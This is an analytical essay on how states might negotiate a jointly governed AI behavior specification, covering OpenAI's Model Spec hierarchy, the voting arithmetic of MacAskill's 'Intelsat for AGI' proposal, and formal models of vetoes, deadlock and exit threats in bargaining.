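# Unanimity, Vetoes and Exit Threats in Writing an International AI Behavior Specification

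## What states would be negotiating, and the voting rules proposed for it

A behavior specification is a document that sets out how an AI model should act. The developer trains the model to follow it, then evaluates the model against it. So far, companies have written their own. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026. If several states owned and governed a frontier AI project together (a joint project), their governments would have to agree on a specification. Each government would have its own laws, rivals and views on what the model should refuse to do.

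No joint project exists today, but people have begun drafting voting rules for one. The drafts differ widely in which governments could block a clause. A government that can block a clause can ask for something in return for letting it through, and one that could leave and build its own AI can probably ask for more.

### What a behavior specification contains

OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it often since, including in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026. That version groups its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

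Governments would probably all sign those five. But the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that values few people would dispute still frequently conflict, and that the document is necessarily about the trade-offs. States would also spend most of a negotiation deciding which value gives way, and in whose favor.

OpenAI settles many of these conflicts by rank, through a "chain of command." The October 2025 version of its Spec set out five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged a year later. At the top are root-level rules, which come only from the Spec and its detailed policies and which nobody can override in conversation. System-level rules come next. Only OpenAI supplies them, and it can vary them by product or by the user's age. Below these are the instructions of developers who build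 on the model, then those of users, and last the guidelines, which are weak defaults that context can displace. Asking the model to talk like a pirate, for example, implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing, but a request for help with a bomb fails because a root-level rule outranks it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a relatively small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, and a larger set of defaults that users or developers can change. The Model Spec also includes rubrics for gray areas and short worked examples, usually a good and a bad answer to a borderline prompt.

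A state negotiating an international specification would have to watch each clause's authority level as closely as its wording. In OpenAI's latest revision of its Model Spec, for example, the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he also reported an AI model's opinion that it made little practical difference. Governments could agree on everything else and still dispute a change like this.

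Ranking clauses by level does not resolve a conflict between two clauses at the top level. Under the October 2025 version, the model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. This is a sensible backstop within one company. But if several states wrote a text by each insisting on its own root-level clause, the rule could apply often, and any state that preferred a passive model would have a reason to insert clauses that conflict with those of other states.

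States would dispute some passages that cause a company little trouble. OpenAI's root-level rules include avoiding behavior that violates laws, and a joint project would have to specify whose laws. The red-line principles forbid using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, terms that governments define very differently. OpenAI also committed in 2025 that localization in its own consumer products would never override anything above guideline level, except where legal compliance requires it. A government that wanted a national version of the model would want to change that commitment. Someone would also have to control the system level, which OpenAI now keeps for itself.

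Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the gap. The difference could affect bargaining, because delegates can accept, reject or trade individual rules, while a description of good character is harder to divide into separate provisions. A conference might find such a description easier to approve as a whole but harder to amend piece by piece. This is a guess, since no group of states has tried to negotiate either kind of document.

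#### From text to model

OpenAI describes the Spec as an interface, not an implementation. It states the behavior the company wants and leaves open how to train models to behave that way. No single method teaches everything in it. One technique, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason over the written rules before it answers, which OpenAI says helps but is not a complete solution. The company usually writes the text zero to three months ahead of what its models do. It admits that its production models do not fully reflect the Spec, because training lags behind revisions, sometimes teaches the wrong thing, cannot cover every situation, and may generalize in ways nobody intended.

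OpenAI also uses the Spec to measure compliance. It gives an automated grader, itself a language model, the Spec, a conversation that includes the tested model's response, and a rubric for the rule being tested. The grader scores the response from 1 to 7 and explains the score. OpenAI takes five such scores and keeps the median. A sentence that a state got into a joint specification would therefore be used both to train models and to test them. But whoever ran the training would have wide discretion over how to put the sentence into practice, so a state that won the vote on the text could still fail to get the behavior it wanted.

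OpenAI's account of its own drafting process is mildly encouraging, though it is little evidence of what nine governments would manage. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. The company reports that real consensus is often possible, especially once people write the trade-offs down precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. Diplomats often do the reverse, making the wording vague enough for everyone to sign. OpenAI's drafters also share an employer, and none of them can leave and use a national chip supply to train a competing model.

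### Unanimity, consensus, veto

Under **unanimity**, a proposal passes only if every member votes for it. Under **consensus**, it passes if no member formally objects. A **veto** is the power of one named member to block a decision that otherwise has enough votes. A **supermajority** rule requires a set share of the votes between one half and all of them, such as two-thirds.

People use "unanimity" and "consensus" almost interchangeably, but the two rules can give different results. Suppose nine states are voting on a clause about political speech. Seven are in favor, one abstains, and one dislikes the clause but would rather not say so in public. The clause fails under unanimity because two members did not vote for it, but it passes under consensus because nobody objected. If the unhappy state does object, the clause also fails under consensus, but everyone then knows which state blocked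 it, an exposure the abstainer avoids under unanimity. Under a two-thirds rule, the clause passes whether or not the unhappy state objects. If the two-thirds rule also gives one named member a veto, the result depends on whether that member is the unhappy state.

The United Nations Security Council combines two of these rules. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no objection from any of the five permanent members. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the permanent members insisted on the veto and everyone else insisted on the supermajority. (Forethought, a research organization, calls this overview a rough note and says that much of it comes from conversations with language models, so it is better for orientation than for fine detail.)

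A state can also have a de facto veto that no treaty names. At the International Monetary Fund, members cast weighted votes, and amendments need 85% of the total. The United States is the only country with more than 15%, so only it can block an amendment alone. It would lose this veto if its share or the threshold fell far enough.

The tradeoffs along this scale are fairly well understood. Forethought's overview cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes for the point that a higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach, because more states must agree, but lowers the risk of exploitation, because the majority can override fewer states. A unanimity rule makes it easier for reluctant states to join a body but harder for the body to act. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but leaves weaker ones more exposed to exploitation.

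### The "Intelsat for AGI" scheme

The most explicit voting rule proposed for an AI's behavior specification comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan for a project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organization that built the first global communications satellite network, and appends a draft treaty in plain English.

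Nine states would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated by equity, and the United States would get 52%. The other founders would get 15%, which must mean 15% between them, since eight shares of 15% would exceed the whole. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", mainly states that have stayed outside but agreed not to train frontier models. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to later members, which could be states or companies. China and the EU are among those that would be invited to buy.

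Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States makes them alone. MacAskill intends this. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over only a relatively small number of decisions and leaving the rest to the United States. These "major" decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, amending the treaty, and setting constraints on the model spec. The draft gives one example of such a constraint, which is that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person.

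If "constraints" covers only something like OpenAI's root level, then the defaults, the examples and most of the remaining text count as ordinary business, and the United States writes them. The draft treaty also has no procedure for deciding whether a disputed clause is a constraint. Under a literal reading, a simple majority decides anything not on the list of major decisions, which would include the question of what belongs on the list.

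#### Working the arithmetic

In the first case, every share carries a vote, and a constraint needs two-thirds of the vote (66.7%) to pass. The other holders have 48% between them, so the United States can block any constraint by itself, and no other single holder can. Even if China bought every share on offer, it would have 23%, well short of the third it would need.

The United States and the eight other founders together hold 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point above the threshold. If the eight split their 15% evenly, each would have a little under 1.9%, and losing any one of them would reduce the founders' share to about 65.1%. A lone dissenting founder, such as New Zealand, therefore could not block a text, but it could force the others to seek votes from outside the founding group.

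All of this depends on two questions that the proposal leaves open, and the possible answers produce very different projects. Companies may buy equity but get no vote, so the first question is whether their shares still count in the total used to calculate two-thirds. The second is whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes at all.

| Counting rule | Total | US share | All nine founders | What the US needs to reach two-thirds |
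|---|---|---|---|---|
| States buy the 23%; every share votes | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% | 14.7 more points |
| States buy the 23%; the good-standing 10% has no vote and drops out of the total | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% | 8 more points |
| Companies buy the 23%, which drops out of the total | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% | Nothing |
| Companies buy the 23%; this and the good-standing 10% both drop out | 67 | 77.6% | 100% | Nothing |
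| Companies buy the 23%; neither block votes, but both stay in the total | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% | All eight other founders |

In the third row, the United States holds 52 of 77 votes, so it can pass a constraint on the AI's values without any other state's support. It could also amend the treaty by itself, including the voting rules. In the last row, the owners and their shares are the same, but any founder with more than a third of a point can block a decision, which amounts to requiring unanimity among the nine.

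The third row, in which the United States has two-thirds by itself, requires a voting total of 78 points or less. If the good-standing share votes, companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points, which seems far-fetched. If that share does not vote, they would need only 12. Since the 23% goes on sale in stages, it may also have no owners when the members vote on the first specification. In that case, if unsold shares do not count, the United States would have 67.5% of the vote.

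#### The missing founders' test

As a second safeguard, MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine) to agree to a major decision. His draft treaty omits this safeguard and requires only two-thirds of vote share. The omission may well be a mistake in a working document, but it changes which members can block a text.

With the founders' test, the United States needs the support of five of its eight partners, however many votes it has. Any four can therefore block a specification, although on an even split they would own only 7.5% of the equity. Without the test, a specification could pass over the objections of all eight partners, who are American allies. The United States has 52 points, and if other governments that had bought 15 of the points on sale voted with it, the total would be 67, enough to pass. Those governments could include China. Under the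 counting rules that give the United States two-thirds by itself, the founders' test would be the only formal check left.

The proposal does include physical checks. MacAskill suggests splitting the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) among the nine founders so that six must agree to unlock them, and giving the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centers. A founder that lost the vote on the specification could still threaten to use these checks, but they are crude tools for a dispute over wording. They are missing from the draft treaty too, and MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly would not accept the kill switches.

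MacAskill defends the 52% on grounds of feasibility, because he thinks the realistic alternative is American domination without any partners. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, states the underlying assumption that the United States is essential and would not accept less. No government has confirmed or denied this. MacAskill also thinks the specifics are almost certainly wrong, and he has grown more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. The scheme is best read as an example of what a voting rule for an AI's values might look like, and of how much a few unsettled words can change who holds a veto.

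### A mutual veto, and three predictions

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement on superintelligence that would give the United States and China a veto each. Neither could lose a vote to the other's allies, which is presumably the least that the two rivals would accept.

The draft, however, restricts AI development rather than setting up a project to build anything. Two governments that shared a veto over a behavior specification would have to agree on much more than prohibitions, including what the model should do when a user asks about Taiwan or a police force wants help with its files. A joint project could not leave these cases undecided, because the model would respond in some way even if the specification didn't cover them.

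Three predictions about such a negotiation sound plausible.

The first is a **lowest common denominator**, a text that goes only as far as the member who wants the least change will accept. In a behavior specification, this would probably mean a few hard rules that nobody disputes and little on anything contested. The contested questions would still have to be decided, some of them by whoever trained the model. OpenAI warns that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate where the boundaries lie and would leave those decisions to the model.

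The second is **deadlock**, in which the members fail to adopt a text, or adopt one and then cannot change it. The project either stops or continues under its existing rules.

The third prediction is a **tilted text**, in which the contested clauses follow the wishes of the states most ready to walk away. A state's readiness to leave would depend on its national fallback project, the AI program it would run afterward, alone or with a few allies. MacAskill's plan already relies on this kind of threat. He suggests that other democracies could get the United States to negotiate by threatening to build their own AGI, as European countries once built Airbus to compete with Boeing.

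The first and third predictions are easy to confuse in practice. Under the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, the United States can block decisions alone and would also have the strongest program of its own if it left, so a text that went exactly as far as Washington wanted would fit either prediction. Distinguishing them requires cases where the most reluctant member and the member best able to leave were different states.

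## What formal models predict when every state can block

Simple voting models can produce either a lowest-common-denominator text or deadlock, and they give the conditions for each. The basic versions assume that no state can leave, so they isolate the effect of the veto from that of an exit threat.

### What a veto costs

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, is the classic account of the trade-off between the risk of exploitation and the difficulty of reaching decisions. Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* models a member choosing a voting rule before it knows which side of future votes it will be on. The member expects external costs, which are the harm that others' decisions do to it, and decision costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement. External costs fall to zero at unanimity, because the member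 can then block anything that would hurt it, but decision costs are highest there. The best rule has the lowest total cost.

Buchanan and Tullock drew curves without numbers. With some invented figures for a group of five, the sum looks like this:

| Votes required | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External cost | 20 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Decision cost | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 10 | 9 | 18 |

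Here the member would choose a four-vote rule. But suppose the decisions could seriously harm it, so that its external costs are 60, 50, 40, 30 and 0. The totals become 60, 51, 43, 36 and 18, and unanimity is now the best rule by far. Buchanan and Tullock expected this wherever a decision could take away something vital, such as property rights. They thought that without near-unanimity, a member might rationally prefer no collective action. Some governments would probably feel that way about clauses on surveillance or military use.

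Decision costs jump when a rule requires the last vote, because no member can then be replaced. If a group of five needs only four votes and one member asks too much, the other three can turn to the fifth. Under unanimity, each member controls a vote the others need, so it can gain by holding out. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains that for the same reason it is easier to get any five members of a group of nine to agree than all the members of a group of five.

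The argument is weaker when members can foresee how they will vote. A government that expects to be in the majority on most clauses has little reason to accept slower decisions in order to protect everyone else. But if it expects to be outvoted on political speech, it will want a veto there, however long that delays the group.

### One clause, five states

A model by the political scientist George Tsebelis predicts which texts can pass from the preferences of veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to any change. A proposal passes only if every veto player prefers it to the reversion point, the rule that applies when no new text is agreed. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis calls the set of proposals that can pass the "winset". He usually calls the reversion point the "status quo", but in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) he grants that "default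 solution" is more accurate, since a failed vote may not leave things as they were.

Five states might negotiate a clause on how firmly an AI should refuse when a government asks for help identifying its critics. The clause can be set anywhere on a scale from 0, where the AI always complies, to 10, where it always refuses. The states, named here for the positions they want, are State 2, State 4, State 6, State 7 and State 9. Each prefers points closer to its own position.

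Suppose the reversion point is 0. State 2's ideal is two points away, so it will accept any text closer to its ideal than that, between 0 and 4. State 4 will accept anything up to 8, and the other three prefer every other point on the scale to 0. All five therefore agree only on texts between 0 and 4. State 2 alone sets that upper limit, so the result is a lowest common denominator, and a state that wanted 9 gets 4 at best. The bargain should fall between 2 and 4, since all five prefer 2 to anything lower, and the exact point depends largely on who writes the draft.

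If the reversion point is 5, States 2 and 4 will accept only a lower number and States 6, 7 and 9 will accept only a higher one, so no change can pass.

Under a three-of-five majority with a reversion point of 0, States 6, 7 and 9 can pass any other text on the scale. With a reversion point of 5, they can pass anything between 5 and 7. If members can keep proposing amendments, the text should settle at 6 in both cases, because 6 beats any lower number with the votes of States 6, 7 and 9, and any higher number with those of States 2, 4 and 6. The reversion point then makes little difference to the result, whereas under unanimity it largely decides it.

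| Reversion point | Unanimity | Four of five | Three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 10 |
| 3 | Nothing passes | 3 to 5 | 3 to 9 |
| 5 | Nothing passes | Nothing passes | 5 to 7 |
| 10 | 8 to 10 | 4 to 10 | 2 to 10 |

Under unanimity, deadlock follows whenever the reversion point is from 2 to 9, the full range of what the states want. A two-thirds requirement, which means four votes out of five, narrows the deadlock zone to 4 to 7. A simple majority reduces it to the single point 6.

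A lowest common denominator results only when all the members want to move away from the reversion point in the same direction. The member that wants the smallest change sets the limit, and the others can move the text at most twice as far as that member would like. If the reversion point were 1 instead of 0, State 2 would accept nothing above 3.

Such a text can also be restrictive. In the bottom row of the table, the AI refuses every request unless the states agree otherwise. State 9 is now the reluctant one, and State 2 has to accept a text of at least 8.

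A lowest common denominator can also turn into deadlock at the next revision. Suppose the five states adopt a text at 3, which then becomes the new reversion point and lies inside the deadlock zone. If a scandal later persuades four of them that 8 would be better, State 2 can keep the text at 3 indefinitely. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1988) called this the joint-decision trap. He argued that unanimity suits a one-off agreement, because nobody joins without expecting to gain, but that in a standing body with no exit, policies grow outdated and a single satisfied member can preserve them. Unanimity can protect a large, expensive program as well as a minimal one. Scharpf's main example was the European Community's farm policy, which kept food prices far above world levels and produced surpluses that the Community had to destroy or dump. The policy cost 16.5 billion ECU (the Community's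 unit of account) in 1984, about 65% of the Community's spending.

### Testing the prediction

In international relations, Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program" holds that where all the important parties must agree, and they judge a measure only on its own merits, collective action goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, argue that the law applies less often than people think. It assumes that states act independently if talks fail. Where an existing common rule stays in force instead, unanimity protects that rule, however ambitious it is.

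The UN sanctions on Iraq are an example. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed them in 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, but once they were in force, any permanent member could veto lifting them. The advantage passed from the sanctions' skeptics to their supporters, even though the voting rule had not changed.

Similarly, at the European Union's treaty conference of 1996–97, a group of governments led by the United Kingdom tried to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. They were the least ambitious participants, and they failed because changing the treaty required unanimity.

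European environmental law provides a more mixed test. In the late 1980s, talks on catalytic converters stalled over small cars under the unanimity rule, and an ambitious standard became possible after the rule changed to majority voting. Hovi and Sprinz count this case against both Underdal's law and Scharpf's trap, though they note that other factors contributed. It is roughly what the veto-player model predicts. The directive on large combustion plants is harder to explain. The United Kingdom was the most reluctant member and had a veto. The other governments compensated its former allies until it stood alone, and it gave way rather than use its veto by itself.

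Tsebelis points to the Single European Act of 1987, which brought qualified majority voting into real use in the Council of Ministers. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. That fits the model, but the governments presumably gave up their vetoes because they wanted a single market, so the voting rule can't be the only cause.

In theory, the European Union's enlargement to 25 members should have made treaty reform even harder, because a wider spread of preferences leaves fewer changes that everyone favors. But König and Finke (2007) describe how a convention with a new drafting method, which first met in 2002, produced a constitutional text within two years. Governments agreed more easily than the theory suggested, but French and Dutch voters, who were also veto players, rejected the treaty in 2005.

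Overall, these cases support the veto-player model better than the idea that the least ambitious state wins. But scholars chose most of them to make a point, so they are poor evidence of how often deadlock occurs.

### Several clauses at once

A specification has many clauses, and states can vote on some of them together. A second clause in the example could set how firmly the AI refuses to write political messaging for a government. Each state wants the same number on both clauses and cares about them equally. The reversion point is 3 on critics and 8 on messaging. If states voted on each clause separately, neither could change, because both numbers lie between 2 and 9.

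Now someone proposes 5.5 on both issues. State 2 dislikes the firmer line on critics but gains more from the softer one on messaging. Its straight-line distance from its ideal, the measure used in Tsebelis's diagrams, falls from about 6.1 to 4.9. State 9 makes the opposite trade and gains just as much, and the three states in the middle gain more, so all five should vote yes.

A package deal of this kind can break a deadlock only if the existing combination of clauses leaves everyone something to gain. If the reversion point were 5 on both clauses, any package would make at least one state worse off.

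Under majority rule, linked clauses can make a text unstable. Unless the states' preferences line up as neatly as they do here, some majority can almost always find a package it prefers to the current one. Tsebelis notes that majorities can even go in circles, preferring text X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. This would make it difficult for engineers to train an AI on the result.

### Bluffing

So far, every state has told the truth about what it wants, but under unanimity State 2 has a reason to misstate its ideal. With a reversion point of 0, it would accept anything up to 4. If it claims that its ideal is 1, the others will believe that it accepts nothing above 2 and may offer it exactly 2, its true ideal. But if it claims that its ideal is 0, they may give up and leave the text at 0, which none of the five states wanted.

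Under a simple majority with free amendments, State 2 gains nothing by bluffing. The text settles at the middle number, which is still 6 if State 2 claims to want 0. State 2 could move the middle only by claiming to want more than 6, and that would move the text further from what State 2 wants.

Buchanan and Tullock's remedy for bluffing is to bargain in small steps, so that less is at stake in each. *The Costs of Decision-Making* illustrates this with two people trading apples and coconuts. The drawback is that if the states raise a clause like this one a point at a time, and each step becomes the new reversion point, State 2 votes for 1 and then 2, but no higher. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer could have reached almost 4.

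Scharpf doubted that concealment matters much among a few governments whose interests are obvious. He may be right about the clause on critics, since a state's laws and policing reveal much about its position. He is less likely to be right about cyberattacks or intelligence work, where governments hide both what they want and what they can already do.

### When only a few states hold vetoes

Limiting the veto to a few states may change nothing, because the positions of the veto holders matter more than their number. Suppose a text needs three votes of five, and only States 2 and 9 can veto it. Every result in the unanimity column of the table stays the same, because any change that both states accept also suits the states between them. In Tsebelis's terms, the two outer players "absorb" the others. If States 4 and 7 hold the vetoes instead, the results match the four-of-five column.

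By the same logic, giving a veto to a new member that wants 5 would not change the range of possible texts. If the reversion point is 0, giving a veto to a new member that wants 1 would cut that range from between 0 and 4 to between 0 and 2.

If the United States and China each had a veto, as in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also giving one to Japan or Canada might make agreement only a little harder on clauses where the two rivals are furthest apart. The added difficulty could be greater on other clauses, such as one on privacy, where a European member might well hold the most extreme position. An additional veto makes no difference only if the state's position lies between those of the other veto holders on every linked clause at once.

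There may also be more vetoes than states. Hovi and Sprinz point out that on some subjects the least enthusiastic German province can determine Germany's position in European negotiations. Similarly, if a government needed its parliament's approval for a specification, the parliament would have a veto too.

### The case for unanimity

The main argument for unanimity is that it protects minorities. Under any other rule, a majority can impose a loss on the rest without compensating them. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a worthwhile change should be able to win everyone's consent, because those who gain can compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. If no payment would satisfy everyone, they argue, the change was not worth making. In their view, only the time and effort needed to reach decisions can justify a lower threshold.

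The economist Joel Guttman objected that unanimity could block a project that brings large benefits to most members and a small loss to a few. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, answer that such a project leaves enough surplus to compensate the few, so a version that everyone accepts must exist. This is true in principle, but members would still have to find that version and negotiate the payment, and a government that objects to a clause on moral or religious grounds may refuse any payment.

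A second argument is legitimacy, since a state can hardly complain about a rule it accepted. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, challenges international law's attachment to state consent. The political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) went further, arguing that decision by universal consent is logically impossible because people cannot escape being subject to the authority of others. With a reversion point of 3, for example, four of the five states want a firmer rule but live under a weaker one that they did not consent to, because State 2 refused to change it.

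Unanimity makes states readier to comply as well as readier to join. Maggi and Morelli model compliance in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003). In their two-member example, a joint action is worth 1 to each member, but only if both take part. Taking part also imposes a burden of 0.5 on a supporter and 1.2 on an opponent. If both act, the supporter gains 0.5 and the opponent loses 0.2, for a combined gain of 0.3. Since neither knows in advance which side it will be on, both would benefit from agreeing that one vote is enough to approve the action. But the opponent can avoid its 0.2 loss by staying out, and nobody can force it to take part. It will comply only if it values future cooperation more than avoiding that loss. If it doesn't, unanimity is the best rule the two can sustain.

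An outvoted state in a joint AI project could not remove a clause from a model that others had trained centrally, so the project would depend less on every member's cooperation than this example does. The state could still withhold chips, money or data, and a project that relied on them would have to take the state's objections seriously.

Reluctant states may also accept a right to leave instead of a veto. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organizations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common in those that use majority or weighted voting, which suggests that a right to leave can serve as insurance for weak members. Unanimity may also make organizations less effective. Forethought cites a survey of people who work at international organizations, in which consensus rules were associated with lower ratings for solving problems.

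Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find every major voting system unsatisfactory because it is hard to both allow efficient decisions and protect members. They suggest quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last, so that members use their votes where they care most. They admit it may be too unusual to be adopted soon.

In Maggi and Morelli's model, when members value the future moderately, the best arrangement is a mixed system, with unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority voting for the rest. The European Union has a similar split between sensitive questions, which require unanimity, and technical ones, which a majority can decide. States writing an AI specification could likewise reserve vetoes for a short list of clauses, but a government that wanted a veto over a clause would have a strong incentive to call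 it high-stakes.

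## What formal models predict when a state can leave

A state with a veto can stop a text from changing, but it is still subject to whatever rule applies in the meantime. A state that can leave can instead run an AI under its own rules. Economists have modeled this kind of bargaining in two ways that people often confuse. In one, the talks may collapse even if nobody wants them to, while in the other they end only if somebody walks out. How much influence a state would gain from a national fallback project is very different in the two models.

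Both describe parties dividing a fixed sum, here 100. For a joint AI project, the 100 would stand for everything the members get from it, including the clauses they want. A text can't be divided as neatly as money, so the shares are only a rough guide to whose wishes the text would reflect.

### When talks may collapse

*Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) models a group that picks a member at random to propose a division and then votes on it. If the proposal fails, the talks may end for good, with a fixed probability. If they end, each member gets its disagreement value, which is whatever it has without a deal. If they continue, a new round begins with a proposer again picked at random.

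Under unanimity, each member's expected share works out as follows:

*expected share = own disagreement value + (100 − the sum of all disagreement values) ÷ number of members*

Suppose States A, B and C have disagreement values of 0, 20 and 40. These total 60, so a deal worth 100 creates a surplus of 40. Each state gets its disagreement value plus a third of the surplus, so the expected shares are 13.3, 33.3 and 53.3.

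To see why, suppose there is a one-in-three chance of collapse after each failed vote. If C votes no, it has a two-thirds chance of another round, where its average share is 53.3, and a one-third chance of ending up with 40. Voting no is therefore worth 48.9 to C on average, so it rejects anything less. By the same reasoning, B's minimum is 28.9 and A's is 8.9. When A proposes, it gives the other two their minimums and keeps 22.2. When someone else proposes, A gets 8.9, so its average is 13.3. A smaller risk of collapse reduces the proposer's advantage, but the average shares stay the same however small the risk becomes.

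In this model, a fallback is valuable to a state even if it is worse than the deal and the state never uses it. In a project with nine members, a state that raised its disagreement value by 10 would gain 8.9, and each of the others would lose 1.1. Every government would therefore have a reason to spend money on a national program just to improve its terms. If the disagreement values add up to more than 100, as with 30, 40 and 50, no deal is possible.

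### When a state has to walk out

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares impatience and the risk that talks will collapse as reasons for bargainers to settle. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey, also covers bargainers who can leave for an outside option.

Suppose two equally patient parties divide 100 by taking turns making offers, with little time between offers. They settle on 50 each. If one of them can reject an offer and leave for something worth 30, the split stays the same, because the threat to give up 50 for 30 is not credible. If the option is worth 60, the other party has to offer 60 to prevent the exit but has no reason to offer more. Economists call this the outside option principle. Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, defines it as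 the idea that only credible outside options affect the outcome.

The table compares the two models for a pair of states, one of which has no fallback at all.

| Value of the other state's fallback | Its share if talks may collapse | Its share if it must choose to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |

The figures in the last column depend on when a party can leave. In the standard version, a party can leave only after rejecting an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant by the economist Avner Shaked in which a party can also leave as soon as the other side rejects its proposal, which lets it present the proposal as final. The other side believes this only in some equilibria, and the theory gives no way to choose among them.

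Outcomes in larger groups are even harder to predict. Shaked also showed that when three reasonably patient parties must all agree, any division can be an equilibrium. Miller and colleagues get a single prediction by assuming that members ignore the history of the talks, which diplomats rarely do. Their formula is therefore more useful for showing who gains from a better fallback than for calculating how much they gain.

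Governments can also try to make a weak threat credible by committing themselves in advance, for example by promising voters that they will quit unless a clause changes. Miettinen and Vanberg's *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023) lets each member declare beforehand that it will reject anything below a certain share, and each declaration has some probability of binding the member. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium that wastes part of what the members could have gained. Efficient equilibria exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. An efficient outcome seems unlikely among nine governments that are all making promises at home they might not keep.

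### Which model fits a national fallback project

When a state can leave, the deal that formal models predict depends mainly on what the state has while the talks continue. Binmore and colleagues use the example of a strike. Each side's income during the strike affects the bargain directly, while an option that a party can take only by abandoning the talks matters only if it is better than the deal that party would otherwise get.

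A government that kept a national AI program running during the negotiations would be like a striking worker with a good income. Delay would do it little harm, so even a program well behind the joint project could get the government better terms. If the government had to find the chips and engineers after leaving, the program would be an outside option, and a mediocre one would not change the terms.

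In the simplest alternating-offers model, which has no collapse and no exit, the more patient party gets the larger share. A party that discounts the future at 5% a year gets two-thirds of the total when the other party discounts it at 10%. In a field that changes as fast as AI, a state with no program of its own would probably be the less patient party.

An election, a war, or a theft of model weights could also end talks that every government wanted to succeed. The greater this risk, the better the disagreement-value formula fits. The formula probably fits the first specification better than later revisions. Once the project was running, its members might have moved their best staff and chips into it, and a state that left would have to rebuild. Under MacAskill's plan, it could not take the model along, because six founders would have to unlock the weights. A state that expected this might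 keep a separate program going as insurance, which would preserve its bargaining power but leave the project with fewer resources. Governments differ enormously in their capacity to run such a program alone.

### Leaving out the expensive partner

A good fallback can lower a party's expected share under majority rule. When the disagreement values are again 0, 20 and 40 but only two of three votes are needed, Miller and colleagues calculate expected shares of 43, 34 and 24 respectively, the reverse of the order under unanimity.

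This happens because a proposer needs only one partner and picks the one who will accept the smallest share. C demands slightly more than B because it would lose less if the talks failed, and even this small difference leads A to choose B every time. B and C both choose A. C therefore joins a winning coalition only when it makes the proposal itself, one time in three, and otherwise gets nothing. Its average of 24 is well below the 40 it would have had if the talks had failed. With disagreement values of 0, 0 and 60, the third member's expected share falls from 73 under unanimity to 25 under majority rule. The group's own laboratory tests support the advantage under unanimity more clearly than the disadvantage under majority rule.

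Majority rule can produce an agreement that leaves every member, including those who voted for it, worse off than if negotiations had collapsed. A member may accept a poor offer because it could be left out of the next one.

But C does so badly partly because it cannot leave. It has to accept the majority's decision and its share of zero, which no treaty could easily force on a major power. Suppose instead that any state left out of a deal could leave and take its disagreement value, and that the remaining two still had 100 to divide. The calculation then gives about 39, 43 and 51, so the state with the best fallback again gets the most. This supports Daßler and colleagues' view that an exit right can serve as insurance.

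C's higher payoff would not necessarily mean more influence over the specification. Two times out of three, it would be outside the project, running its own AI, while A and B wrote the text without it. Its threat to leave would affect the wording only if its departure deprived the others of something they valued, such as chips, data or money. A and B would then have less than 100 to divide without C, and they might prefer to accept its demands.

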